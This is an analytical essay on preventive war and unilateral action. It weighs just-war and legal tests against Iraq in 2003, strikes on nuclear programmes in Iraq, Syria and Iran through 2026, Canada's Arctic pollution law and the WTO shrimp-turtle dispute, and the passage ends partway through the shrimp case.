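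The argument that a small chance of a catastrophic attack can justify preventive war has some merit. A 1% chance of an attack that kills a million people is as bad, in expectation, as the certain loss of 10,000 lives. But if a government went to war over every such danger, 99 out of 100 of those wars would be against threats that would never have materialised, and each war would kill people too. The argument also lets the attacker rely on secret intelligence and on its opinion of a regime's character, so other countries have to take its word.

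Other nations had reasons to hesitate over the doctrine of pre-emption. The 2002 US National Security Strategy, which set it out, also stressed the need to preserve America's global military superiority (PBS, 2002), so a suspicious reader could take the doctrine as a means to that end. The strategy warned other nations not to use pre-emption as a pretext for aggression, but Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* describes their frustration that the United States had granted the right to itself and not to them.

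A government that claims a right to preventive war can't easily deny it to others. In 2004 the UN's High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, which Secretary-General Kofi Annan set up after the invasion of Iraq, accepted that a state may strike first against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. The panel rejected unilateral action against more distant threats because "allowing one to so act is to allow all." It said that a state with good arguments and good evidence for preventive force should take them to the Security Council, which can authorise such force if it chooses.

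The Panel added that if the Council refuses, there will by definition be time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and then to consider force again. But a state may lose the chance to prevent a threat long before an attack is imminent, for instance because the rival is moving its laboratories into a mountain. The Panel also admitted that the Council's decisions had often been inconsistent and unpersuasive, but its remedy was to improve the Council, which is little help to a state that has to decide this year.

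One of the Panel's five criteria for authorising force is proper purpose, which requires the primary aim to be halting or averting the threat, whatever other motives may be involved. A state that would also welcome its rival's defeat can still meet this criterion. The other criteria are the seriousness of the threat, last resort, proportional means, and a reasonable chance of success without consequences worse than those of inaction.

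### Walzer, Doyle and the risk of abuse

Michael Walzer had already looked for a position between Webster's test, which allows little more than a reflex, and a general licence to attack rising powers. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he rejects wars fought merely to preserve the balance of power, since power shifts all the time and a neighbour's growth is not in itself a wrong. But he thinks a state may strike before an attack is imminent if its adversary clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger.

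Walzer's main example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, after Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping and moved its army into Sinai. He thinks President Nasser might have been content to keep the straits closed and the army in place without a war, but he still judges the attack legitimate because Israel could not have lived safely under that threat. His conditions concern what the adversary has said and done, so outsiders can check them at least in part. A state that merely grows richer and better armed does not meet them, however frightened its neighbours are.

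Preble's review sets out Doyle's four standards for judging anticipatory self-defence. Lethality is the likely loss of life if nobody removes the threat, and likelihood is the probability that the threat will come about. Legitimacy covers the traditional just-war requirements that the response be proportionate, necessary and properly deliberated. Legality covers whether the threatening state has broken the law, for example by acquiring its weapons in breach of a treaty, and whether the response breaks it as little as possible. Doyle defends the American blockade during the Cuban missile crisis as justified prevention, but thinks an invasion of Cuba would have been unjustified.

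He explained at the Carnegie Council how a president should use them. Suppose a terrorist group that has already attacked American embassies acquires a nuclear weapon, and the country sheltering it refuses to act. The president should take the evidence to Congress and then to the Security Council. If a permanent member vetoes action without good reason, the president should return to Congress for a declaration of war, try diplomacy once more, and then order a strike designed to spare civilians. Afterwards, a national and an international commission should examine the president's actions. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane have proposed a fuller scheme of accountability for preventive force.

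Koh accepted the standards for the Security Council, but not for states acting alone, because he said governments can manipulate them. In 2000 he spent three days in meetings with the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Il, who had terrible weapons and made many threats. Koh said he could have argued then that all four standards were satisfied and that the United States should strike at once. He thought the later years of diplomacy showed how bad an idea a strike would have been.

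He also feared what would happen once every country had the same permission. Each would have to worry that a less rational neighbour might misjudge the danger and attack, and that worry would make attacking first look more reasonable. In this security dilemma, states would soon be responding to "an inkling of a premonition" of a threat, and they would have a legal defence for doing so.

Koh preferred a flat prohibition. A driver who runs a red light to save a busload of children has broken the law and can plead necessity afterwards, but nobody should authorise drivers in advance to run red lights when they think it justified. The prohibition might also help outsiders judge motive, because a state that knows it will have to defend an illegal act has more reason to act only in a real emergency. It is still a weak test of motive, because a powerful state that expects to gain a great deal from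 a war may not mind being called a lawbreaker.

Koh added that people who drive in the breakdown lane try to get out of it quickly. By the same reasoning, how soon an attacker withdraws is some evidence of its motive, though an army that withdraws quickly may abandon the people it claimed to protect.

Doyle replied that his procedure would restrain presidents more than Koh's rule, because they would have to argue their case beforehand instead of deciding in the Oval Office and explaining afterwards. He also thought that Webster's test could make a state wait too long, since nobody can deter suicide terrorists who have acquired a weapon of mass destruction. He was closer to Koh on the law, however. Preble quotes his conclusion that unilateral anticipatory self-defence should be legal only if it meets the *Caroline* standards. Doyle meant his own standards for the Council, and for the rare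 government that has decided to break the law.

Preble objects that the debate assumes preventive war works. A state may be right about the danger and still leave everyone worse off by fighting, as he thinks the difficulties in Iraq showed.

### Iraq in 2003

When the strategy appeared, American officials stated as fact that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was actively pursuing nuclear ones, according to *U.S. National Security Strategy Based on American Values*, an article from DVIDS, the American military's media service. In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm, and inspectors returned after almost four years away.

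The UN weapons inspectors reported to the Security Council on 7 March 2003. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, said his team had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and that documents describing a purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the inspections for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, had found no evidence of the mobile biological laboratories that the United States had described. Iraq was destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range but had not accounted for all its old weapons. Blix said he needed months to settle the remaining questions, but the invasion began less than two weeks later.

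| Test | What it requires | Iraq in March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| *Caroline* formula | An attack so close that there is no time to deliberate | No sign of an attack, and governments had debated for months |
| UN Charter | Self-defence or Security Council authorisation | No armed attack by Iraq; the United States and Britain relied mainly on earlier Council resolutions |
| 2002 strategy | A grave threat, even if its time and place are uncertain | Met, if the intelligence was right |
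| Walzer | Intent to injure, active preparation, and greater danger in waiting | A hostile regime, but no known preparations to attack |
| Doyle | Lethality, likelihood, legitimacy and legality | Not necessary, in Doyle's view, because sanctions were working |

Of the tests in the table, only the 2002 strategy's verdict depended on whether the intelligence about Iraq's weapons was right. Doyle, for instance, thought it well worth keeping such weapons from Saddam Hussein, because an Iraq that could have threatened Israel or Europe with them would have been nearly impossible to drive out of Kuwait in 1991. This concern about bargaining power is much like Fearon's. But Saddam had not used his chemical weapons against American forces or Israel in that war, and Doyle saw no reason to think deterrence would fail later.

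The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies sent to search for weapons of mass destruction, reported its main findings in the autumn of 2004. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The group found some old chemical shells but no stockpiles and no sign of a concerted effort to restart the nuclear work. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. Supporters of the war could therefore say that the danger was real but further away than they had thought, which made it a weaker reason for invading in March 2003.

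The failure to find weapons showed that the claim was false, but it didn't prove that the people who made it were lying. Suppose, using invented numbers, that invaders who sincerely rely on intelligence find no weapons 20% of the time, while those who use the weapons as a pretext find none 50% of the time. An onlooker who was 50% confident that the motive was protective should then be about 29% confident after no weapons are found. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that American agencies had overstated their evidence, but it found no sign that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements. These findings support the view that the analysts, at least, made an honest mistake.

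The decision not to wait is stronger evidence of intent. A government concerned only with the weapons had good reason to give Blix the months he said he needed, especially since the inspectors were finding so little. The administration's defenders could answer that Iraq cooperated only because an army stood on its border, and that the army could not stay there indefinitely. But keeping it there a little longer would have cost far less than a war.

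The justifications also changed. Koh told the Carnegie Council that the case for war had begun with pre-emption and moved on to disarmament, humanitarian intervention, democracy, regime change and long-term peace. A government can have several reasons for a war, and some of these had been raised before the invasion. But when the main reason no longer holds and the policy stays the same, observers may reasonably wonder how much that reason ever mattered. Gallup found that the share of Americans who believed the administration had deliberately misled the public about the weapons rose from about three in ten in mid-2003 to about half by 2005.

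Saddam Hussein also helped to mislead American officials. According to the Iraq Survey Group, he wanted Iran to think that he might still have weapons of mass destruction, so he never made it entirely clear that he had none. The officials took these evasions, which were meant to hide his weakness, as a sign of guilt.

Distrust over the Iraq war continued after the war ended. In August 2013 the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked the House of Commons to support, in principle, military action against Syria over a chemical attack near Damascus. He acknowledged that Iraq had poisoned public opinion on military intervention, and he lost the vote by 285 to 272. The following month United Nations inspectors confirmed that the attackers had used sarin.

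## Strikes on nuclear programmes and how they were judged

The 2003 invasion of Iraq targeted suspected weapons but also overthrew the government. A strike on a nuclear programme can be much narrower, which lets observers compare what the attacker destroyed with the danger it said it feared. The best-known cases are Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and Syria's Al Kibar site in 2007, and the Israeli and American attacks on Iran since June 2025. The table gives Iran two columns because the war that began in February 2026 had far wider aims than the June 2025 strikes.

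| Question | Osirak, 1981 | Al Kibar, 2007 | Iran, June 2025 | Iran, from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How near was a weapon? | Years away, with the reactor not yet running | Reactor almost finished, but no known plant to extract plutonium | Uranium close to weapons grade, but no public proof of work on a bomb | Further away than in June 2025 |
| What did the attacker hit? | One reactor site | One building | Israel: nuclear and missile sites, commanders, scientists. United States: three nuclear sites | Leaders, navy, missiles, security forces, nuclear sites |
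| What did it say? | Self-defence | Nothing until 2018 | Self-defence, at the last opportunity | Self-defence in a war already under way |
| Who condemned it? | The whole Security Council | Syria, North Korea and few others | Russia, China and many others, but not the Council | Russia, China, Spain and others, but not the Council |
| What else did it gain? | Israel stayed the region's only nuclear power | The same, without a public confrontation | A weaker Iranian missile force and air defence | A dead supreme leader and a shattered navy, but also a long war |

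### Osirak

Iraq bought Osirak from France in the 1970s as a research reactor. Reactors turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, and Israel said Saddam Hussein wanted Osirak to make plutonium for one. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it began operating. The Israeli government said it had chosen a Sunday so that foreign workers would be away, and had acted early because bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician.

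These precautions fit either motive, but the prime minister, Menachem Begin, gave observers more evidence when he announced afterwards that Israel would not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction. His claim now extended beyond one reactor to deciding which weapons Israel's enemies could have, for as long as Israel had the aircraft to enforce it. Begin also faced an election three weeks later, so some Israelis suspected that he wanted votes as well as safety.

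In *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the UN Security Council strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. It also called on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, which include inspections to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. All fifteen Council members, including the United States, voted for the resolution, but the Council imposed no sanctions.

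Iraq's legal position was strong. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which five states may keep nuclear weapons and all other members promise never to acquire them. IAEA inspectors had visited Osirak and found no breach. Israel had never joined the treaty. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said her government thought Israel had broken the UN Charter only because it had not exhausted peaceful means. Israel could answer that it had tried them, since *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a 2004 thesis, recounts that Israeli policymakers used diplomatic pressure to delay Iraq's programme before turning to force. Kirkpatrick's objection left open whether Israel would have had a right to strike once diplomacy had clearly failed.

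### Al Kibar

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria, and Israel said nothing about it. Syria complained that Israeli planes had entered its airspace but denied that they had hit anything important. The following April, American officials announced that the building had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Their analysts had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel.

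Both governments had reasons to keep quiet. The NPT obliged Syria to declare any reactor to the IAEA, so President Bashar al-Assad could not protest about losing one without admitting a breach. Publicity would also have put him under pressure to retaliate, and Israeli leaders thought he was less likely to do so if nobody humiliated him. Other governments did not have to judge the strike, because Israel had made no protective claim for them to accept or reject and Syria did not press the Council for a condemnation. Few Arab governments liked Assad enough to take up a grievance that he was playing down.

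The muted reaction is therefore poor evidence that these governments saw the strike as legitimate, because nobody had asked them to judge it. Israel's silence is also only weak evidence of its motive. A state that wants to intimidate its whole region has some reason to advertise what it can do. By staying silent for more than ten years, Israel gave up the public part of that benefit, but it also avoided having to justify itself.

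Striking first and explaining later also destroyed evidence. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then led the IAEA, complained that nobody had given his inspectors the intelligence while they could still have checked it. Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building there. The agency did not conclude until 2011 that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor. Its board then reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. If Israel had shared its photographs in the summer of 2007, inspectors might have proved Israel's case, but Syria might have fuelled the reactor while arguing with them over access.

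### Iran in June 2025

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA. Most power reactors need less than 5%, and weapons usually need about 90%. The agency counts about 42 kilograms of 60% material as enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten. It still had to build the bombs, and American intelligence chiefs had testified in March that it was not doing so. A few days into the war, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make a weapon.

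Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Danon and Sa'ar (2025) told the Security Council in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* that reliable intelligence had shown Iran accelerating a secret effort to build a bomb, and that this was the "last window of opportunity" to stop it. They also cited Iran's missile attacks on Israel in 2024, its support for armed groups around Israel, and the statement by its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that Israel was a cancerous tumour that must and would be eradicated. The day before the attack, the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations.

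Outsiders could check the missiles, the speech and the board's finding. These gave Israel good reason to fear an Iranian bomb, but its case for attacking that week depended on the secret intelligence. American negotiators were still talking to Iran and had scheduled another round of talks for 15 June. Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work, says President Donald Trump had earlier opposed an Israeli plan for a joint strike because he preferred to negotiate, but then appeared to welcome Israel's attack.

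Some lawyers accept anticipatory self-defence, a doctrine descended from the *Caroline* test. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* explains that, for them, the first question was whether Israel meant to pre-empt something that would count as an armed attack. A nuclear attack obviously would, but there was dispute over whether Iran had decided to launch one, or even to build the bomb.

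Israel's targets went well beyond the nuclear programme. On the first day it struck more than 100 sites, including missile factories and command posts, according to L'Orient Today. Missiles could have carried a nuclear warhead, so these attacks fit the stated aim. Its later strikes on the state broadcaster and on Evin prison in Tehran are harder to connect with a bomb. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu also told Iranians that Israel was clearing their path to freedom.

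The United States kept its part narrower, bombing the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The US Mission to the United Nations, in its *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.* (2025), told the Council that the action was "directed solely against the Iranian nuclear programme" and that Washington still wanted a deal. Hours after the bombing, Trump had asked on social media why there shouldn't be a change of regime. But a ceasefire took hold within two days and the Americans stopped. Stopping was better evidence of a limited aim than the letter, because a president determined to overthrow the Iranian government would have had reason to continue while its air defences were down.

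Iran called the Israeli attack a test of the Security Council's resolve. Russia, China and many other states condemned it, while the G7, a group of seven large Western-aligned economies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. The Council passed no resolution against the attackers. The United States was by then one of them and could have vetoed any such resolution, so the outcome is weak evidence of what the other fourteen members believed.

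### When the aims widened

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, killing Khamenei on the first day. In its *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), the US Mission said the purposes were to protect American forces and allies and to keep trade moving through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran had often threatened shipping there but blocked the strait only after the attack. The US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) lists the objectives as destroying Iran's missiles, missile production, navy and "other security infrastructure", and ensuring that it never has nuclear weapons. Neither document names regime change as an aim, but Trump and Netanyahu urged Iranians to take over their government. Trump also talked of taking Iran's oil.

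A strike's aims affect how an onlooker judges the motive behind it, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that a protective government would strike only nuclear sites and then offer talks, and a 0.4 probability that a dominating government would do the same. Seeing this limited strike would raise an undecided onlooker's confidence in the protective motive from 50% to 60%. Suppose also that the probability of choosing a war to overthrow the rival government is 0.2 for the protective government and 0.6 for the dominating one. Seeing that war instead would lower the onlooker's confidence from 50% to 25%.

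Supporters of the wider war could object that a sincere protector might well choose it. Iran can rebuild its facilities, so bombing them only delays a weapon if the same people still want one. This reasoning is sound if the regime itself is the danger, but it also justifies destroying nearly anything that keeps the regime strong, and a state seeking dominance would want to destroy the same things. An attacker who relies on it needs to show restraint in other ways, such as accepting an available settlement. American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva two days before the war began. In April Trump said he did not care about Iran's enriched uranium because it was so far underground. He may have been bargaining or boasting, but someone who mainly feared an Iranian bomb would be expected to care a great deal about the uranium.

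The State Department's legal argument made the motive harder to test. Its lawyers argued that the conflict of June 2025 had never ended, because the ceasefire was only a pause for negotiations and all sides kept preparing to fight. They did not rely on a claim that an attack was imminent. They said a state in a continuing conflict need not show again that force is necessary and proportionate, though they thought the United States could do so. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* points out that this account, the administration's longest, appeared almost two months after the war began.

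Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* gives reasons to doubt that argument. The ceasefires of 2025 had sharply reduced the fighting, and the June strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back, so the danger was less urgent. The essay adds that Michael Schmitt, a lawyer who had been open to treating Israel's June 2025 operation as lawful anticipatory self-defence, saw no similar justification in 2026. If the State Department were right, one justified exchange of fire could license attacks months later, when the danger had shrunk. Observers would then lose one of their better ways to judge whether a state acted out of fear or ambition, which is to ask whether the attack was necessary.

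More than 100 international law experts signed a letter in Just Security warning that the American strikes violated the UN Charter. An essay in Just Security replies that many critics are too certain about a complicated situation. It quotes the law professor Julian Ku, who complains that the law classifies every strike as lawful or unlawful and leaves little room to distinguish between very different uses of force.

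Many Western governments were more forgiving than the lawyers. According to the Just Security essay on the crossroads over Iran, Canada and Australia supported the operation within hours. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said this was no time to lecture allies whose goals Germany shared but could not achieve itself. Belgium's foreign minister conceded that the operation broke the rules but thought global security justified it. Spain and Italy denied that it was legal, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response. The Security Council condemned Iran's retaliation against its Arab neighbours by thirteen votes to none, with two abstentions.

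The essay attributes part of this tolerance to Iran's conduct. In January 2026 the regime had killed thousands of protesters, and after the attack it fired on neighbouring states. Western governments' reactions don't show that they believed the attackers' claim to be acting protectively, because a government can welcome the defeat of a regime it detests while thinking that the victor acted out of ambition.

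### The double-standard charge

Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, though it has never confirmed this, and the United States has thousands. Critics therefore accuse both of using force to deny other countries weapons that they keep themselves. In *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, Chellaney (2025) describes Israel's attack as an attempt to preserve its nuclear monopoly and warns that the attack may encourage the spread of nuclear weapons. Iran's complaints to the UN cite the precedent of Osirak. The New Region's *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025) reports that Iran invoked Resolution 487 in June 2025. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi (2026), did so again after strikes on a heavy-water plant and a uranium-processing site in March 2026.

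One reply is based on the treaty. Iran promised not to build nuclear weapons, and in return gained a recognised right to civilian nuclear technology. If Iran used that technology to approach a bomb, it broke the agreement, while Israel, which never joined, did not. Latvia's ambassador took a similar position at the Security Council in March 2026, when her *Statement* on non-proliferation put Iran's nuclear programme and its breach of its obligations at the centre of the hostilities (Pavļuta-Deslandes, 2026).

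Iran owed the world answers that Israel did not, because Iran had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel had not. That does not explain why Israel or the United States should punish Iran with bombs, since the treaty gives no member that power and, under the IAEA's rules, serious breaches go to the Security Council. The recognised nuclear powers also promised in the treaty to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and many other members think they have not kept that promise. The argument from treaty membership does not support Israel's strike on Osirak either, because inspectors had found no breach by Iraq. It better supports the strike on Al Kibar, because Syria had breached its obligations, though only a few governments knew this at the time.

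A reply based on declared threats fits Iran better. Iranian leaders have called for Israel's disappearance for decades. They have also armed groups that attack Israel, and in 2024 they fired hundreds of missiles at it. Israel has not called for the destruction of Iran as a country. People who reject the idea that only some nations are entitled to the bomb can still think it worse for a state to have one if its leaders talk of eradicating a neighbour. But leaders who call for eradication do not always plan it, and a government that wants a pretext can find threatening speeches in most hostile countries. The argument also supports monitoring and deterring Iran, so justifying a strike requires the further claim that deterrence would fail.

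Research suggests that hostility matters a good deal in whether one state strikes another's nuclear programme. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They tested whether states were more likely to do so when the two had fought before, when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies diverged.

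In Fuhrmann and Kreps's model, pairs of countries with earlier violent conflict were more likely to reach the point of an attack or a plan for one. The coefficient was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, and an estimate nearly three times its standard error would rarely arise by chance. Fox and colleagues obtained the same result in 2020 from the original data and code, according to a page about Fuhrmann and Kreps. Fuhrmann and Kreps also found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation holds attackers back, according to a summary of their work.

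This pattern supports part of the double-standard charge, because states seem to choose targets based on enmity rather than by strictly enforcing a common rule. Israel and the United States can accept this and reply that enmity makes a bomb dangerous. A history of war gives a state more reason both to fear its rival and to want to dominate it, so the statistics can't show which motive is at work either.

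The charge of a double standard would be much weaker if attackers accepted limits on themselves. The UN Security Council asked Israel in Resolution 487 to admit inspectors, and Egypt and Iran have promoted a Middle East free of nuclear weapons since 1974. Israel says that such a zone must wait for a general peace, which is understandable for a small country whose neighbours have invaded it. But Israel has therefore offered no date for discussing its own nuclear weapons, although it has been the most active state in preventing others in the region from getting them.

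### Whether strikes delay weapons

A protective government would have a good reason to bomb nuclear programmes if bombing reliably stopped them. Defenders of the Osirak raid think it stopped Iraq's. The journalist Jeffrey Goldberg, quoted on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, wrote that the raid halted Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions forever. Defenders can also point out that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

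Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used newly available Iraqi sources and reached a more mixed conclusion. The attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but it also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was very inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarises her finding that, before the raid, the programme was drifting, political support for a weapon was inconsistent, and the reactor was poorly suited to making one. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam increased the programme's scientists and funding tenfold after the raid.

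The political scientist Dan Reiter had already argued that Osirak was ill equipped to make plutonium for a bomb, and that France would probably have cut off the fuel if Iraq had tried. Iraqi scientists' later accounts call for some caution, since the scientists may prefer to describe their bomb programme as a response to an attack. But the growth of the programme after 1981 is hard to dispute.

A strike can delay a nuclear programme but make the state more determined to build a bomb. In an invented example, a state has a 30% chance of deciding to build a bomb, which would take it five years. A strike raises that chance to 90% but lengthens the work to twelve years. Ten years after the strike, the chance that the state has a bomb is zero instead of 30%, and the strike looks like a success. After fifteen years, the chance is 90% instead of 30%. The strike would still lower the chance of a bomb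 at fifteen years if there were more than a two-in-three chance that something else would stop the slower programme but would not have stopped the quicker one.

Iraq's programme ended after the American-led coalition bombed its nuclear sites during the 1991 war over Kuwait and inspectors dismantled what was left. In Syria, civil war broke out four years after the raid, and Islamic State later overran the region around Al Kibar. Many people who had condemned Israel's earlier raid in Iraq were glad that no reactor was there. Israel could not have counted on either outcome, but gaining time for unforeseen events is a reasonable part of the case for striking.

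Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from the journal *International Security*, concludes that discriminate attacks may temporarily halt a programme, but can drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. According to the brief, these risks are likely to be worst where the target already has advanced nuclear skills, as Iran does.

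Iran's programme is smaller than it was, but outsiders know less about it. In October 2026, International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Referred Iran's File to Security Council* (2026) reported that the IAEA had referred Iran's case to the UN Security Council and that Iran was still refusing access to its damaged sites. The Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026) reported that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, again refused inspections at the end of November and asked for a condemnation of the US-Israeli strikes. On 7 December he said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country and that Iran would rebuild, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

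Iran may be hiding work on a bomb, or it may fear that anything inspectors record will help guide the next air raid. It also accuses the IAEA of failing to respond to attacks on sites under the agency's safeguards, as Press TV reported in September. Until inspectors return, nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how long the strikes have delayed its nuclear programme. The fighting, which paused in April and again in June, has continued since July.

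### Comparing the verdicts

The unanimous vote against Israel's raid on Osirak in 1981 and the divided reactions to the attack on Iran in 2025 could reflect different circumstances rather than greater tolerance of preventive strikes. Iraq was in good standing with inspectors in 1981, unlike Iran in 2025. The United States was improving its relations with Iraq at the time of the Osirak raid, but by 2025 it had been hostile to Iran for over forty years. It also joined the 2025 attack, whereas it could judge the Osirak raid from outside. Each of these differences would make a harsher verdict on Osirak likely even if every government had applied the same standard both times.

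The two rounds of attacks on Iran make a better comparison, because they were only eight months apart and involved the same attackers, target and treaty. By the second round the attackers had broader aims and the nuclear danger was smaller, so Schmitt judged it more harshly on legal grounds. Many Western governments did not become more critical, which suggests that they gave more weight to their alliance with Washington and their dislike of Tehran than to these changes. But the killing of protesters in January came between the two rounds, so nobody can say how those governments would have judged the same war against a less brutal regime.

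Iran had bombed Osirak on 30 September 1980, eight months before Israel did, and the Security Council did not condemn the raid. Iran's raid did little damage, and the two countries were already at war, so the attacker's identity may not explain the lenient response. After the 1991 Gulf War, the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, gave the general who had commanded Israel's air force in 1981 a photograph of the ruined reactor, with a note thanking him for making the Americans' job easier. By then Americans had learned how far Iraq's later nuclear programme had advanced, but they had also just fought Iraq.

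## Environmental measures imposed without agreement

States and companies can also extend their control by protecting nature. A law against polluting ships or careless fishing does not kill anyone and may bring all the benefits promised, so its opponents tend to argue about who had the right to decide. Judges have heard several such disputes and have mostly ruled without trying to establish anyone's motive.

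### Canada's Arctic waters

In 1969 an American oil company sent a strengthened tanker, the *Manhattan*, through the Northwest Passage between Canada's Arctic islands to see whether ships could carry Alaskan oil that way. The United States did not ask Canada's permission, because it regarded the passage as open to all ships. The next year Canada's Parliament passed the Arctic Waters Pollution Prevention Act. It let officials set standards for ships up to 100 nautical miles from the Arctic coast and turn away ships that did not meet them. Most of that water was then high seas, where generally only the country whose flag a ship flew could regulate it.

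The US State Department replied that international law gave no basis for the Act, and that other countries might copy it to restrict shipping elsewhere. Canada had a good environmental case, since oil spilled among ice is extremely hard to clean up. It also stood to gain territorially, because every ship that obeyed the Act would strengthen its claim to the passage. Pierre Trudeau's government asked only for power over pollution instead of declaring the whole area Canadian. But it also told the International Court of Justice that it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over disputes about the Act, arguing that the law on such pollution was too undeveloped for a court to apply. Canada probably feared losing, but that is poor evidence of its motive, since a sincere protector with a weak legal case would also have stayed out of court.

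Twelve years later, Canada got most of what it wanted in an article on icy waters, which it negotiated with the United States and the Soviet Union at the conference that produced the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The article, reproduced in Arctic Governance's *UNCLOS Article 234*, lets coastal states enforce "non-discriminatory laws and regulations" against pollution from ships in the ice-covered parts of their exclusive economic zones. These zones extend up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, twice as far as the Act did. The article applies only where ice covers the area for most of the year and makes navigation exceptionally dangerous. The rules must have due regard to navigation and be based on the best available science.

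Other states could accept this partly because it gave the same power to every country with such a coast, including the Soviet Union, which had the longest. Another article exempted warships, whose freedom of movement was important to the US Navy. The conference was also creating exclusive economic zones, so power over ships 100 miles out no longer seemed extraordinary. In 1985 Canada dropped its refusal to defend the Act in court.

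The United States could hardly object to unilateral claims on principle, because President Harry Truman had claimed the resources of the continental shelf off the American coast in 1945. Many governments followed with their own claims. *Evaluation of United States Oceans Policy*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, notes that in 1969 the International Court of Justice called Truman's proclamation "the starting point of the positive law on the subject". Truman's claim and Canada's both became law after other states found that they could have the same right. The Bush administration seemed to reserve the right of preventive war it claimed for itself, and its claim did not get such support.

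Article 234 did not end the dispute. The United States has never joined the Convention and still denies that the passage is Canada's internal waters. In 2010 Canada made larger ships report to it before entering its Arctic waters, and said that Article 234 fully justified the rule. Elsewhere the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, reviews many of the special rules that coastal states want to impose. Article 234 doesn't mention such a review, so Canada largely judges its own measures. Warming may test Canada's motive, because once ice no longer covers the passage for most of the year, the reason for the special power will be gone and Canada will have to decide whether to give it up.

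### Shrimp and turtles at the WTO

Sea turtles drown in shrimp nets because they cannot surface to breathe. The United States requires its trawlers to use turtle excluder devices, which are grids that steer turtles out through a flap while the shrimp pass into the net. In 1989 Congress passed Section 609, which bans imports of shrimp caught in ways that harm turtles unless the US government certifies the exporting country. Officials at first applied the ban only around the Caribbean and the western Atlantic, but an environmental group won a court order that extended it worldwide from May 1996.

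India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to *US – Shrimp*, a commentary on the case, the United States did not openly dispute that the ban broke the general rule against import prohibitions. It relied instead on the exceptions in Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. One of them covers measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources, if the state also restricts its own production or consumption. The article's opening paragraph, which lawyers call the chapeau, also bars a state from applying its measure in a way that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail, or to a "disguised restriction on international trade".

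The requirement to restrict one's own producers works a little like a costly signal of protective intent, since a government that only wanted to keep foreign shrimp out would rather not burden its own fleet. The signal was weak in this case because American shrimpers, once they had to pay for the devices, had a commercial reason to want foreign fleets to pay too or lose the market.

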